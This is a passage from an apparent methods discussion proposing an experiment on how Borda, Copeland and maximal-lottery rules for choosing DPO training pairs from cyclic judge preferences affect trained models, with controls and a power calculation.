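A cleaner experiment would hold everything constant except the selected response. The researchers would sample eight responses to each prompt from one model, have a judge compare every pair in both orders, and save the probabilities in a table. They would apply every rule to the same table, so that none could benefit from extra comparisons. They would keep only the prompts without a Condorcet winner, because rules that always elect a Condorcet winner can disagree only on those prompts.

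The cycle rates of recent judges suggest that about 10–16% of eight-response sets lack a Condorcet winner, if errors are independent. Collecting 5,000 such sets would therefore mean sampling responses to roughly 30,000–50,000 prompts. Looking for a Condorcet winner first, as described earlier, would avoid more than half of the comparisons on most of these prompts.

DPO would suit this test better than reinforcement learning, because its training data stay fixed and it doesn't require choosing how far apart to space the rewards. Each prompt would provide one chosen/rejected pair. The rejected response would be the same under every rule and would have to lose to every member of the top cycle, as D does in the four-response example. The chosen response would be B under the Borda rule, a random choice among A, B and C under the Copeland rule, and a draw with probabilities of 73%, 18% and 9% under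 the maximal lottery. Any consistent difference between the trained models would then come from the rule.

Two controls would show how much the trained models can differ by chance. The first would be to train several models under the Copeland rule, with different random choices among the tied responses. The second would be to train a model under each rule on prompts whose Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score. All the rules choose the same response for these prompts, so the models should differ only by chance.

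The number of runs matters as well. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs per rule needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% level is about

$$\frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Liu and colleagues used five runs per rule and observed a standard deviation of one point. With that much variation, detecting a one-point difference between rules would take about 16 runs per rule, and a half-point difference about 63. Training only on prompts where the rules disagree should make the difference larger and reduce the number of runs needed.

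Models trained with different rules could still get the same average score. If A, B and C are equally good in different ways, a model that always writes B may score the same as one that mostly writes A. The researchers should therefore also measure what kind of answers each model writes, such as how often it favours accuracy, clarity or brevity when these conflict. They should have people compare the trained models' answers with each other on new prompts, and report the results separately for prompts that produce cycles and prompts that don't.
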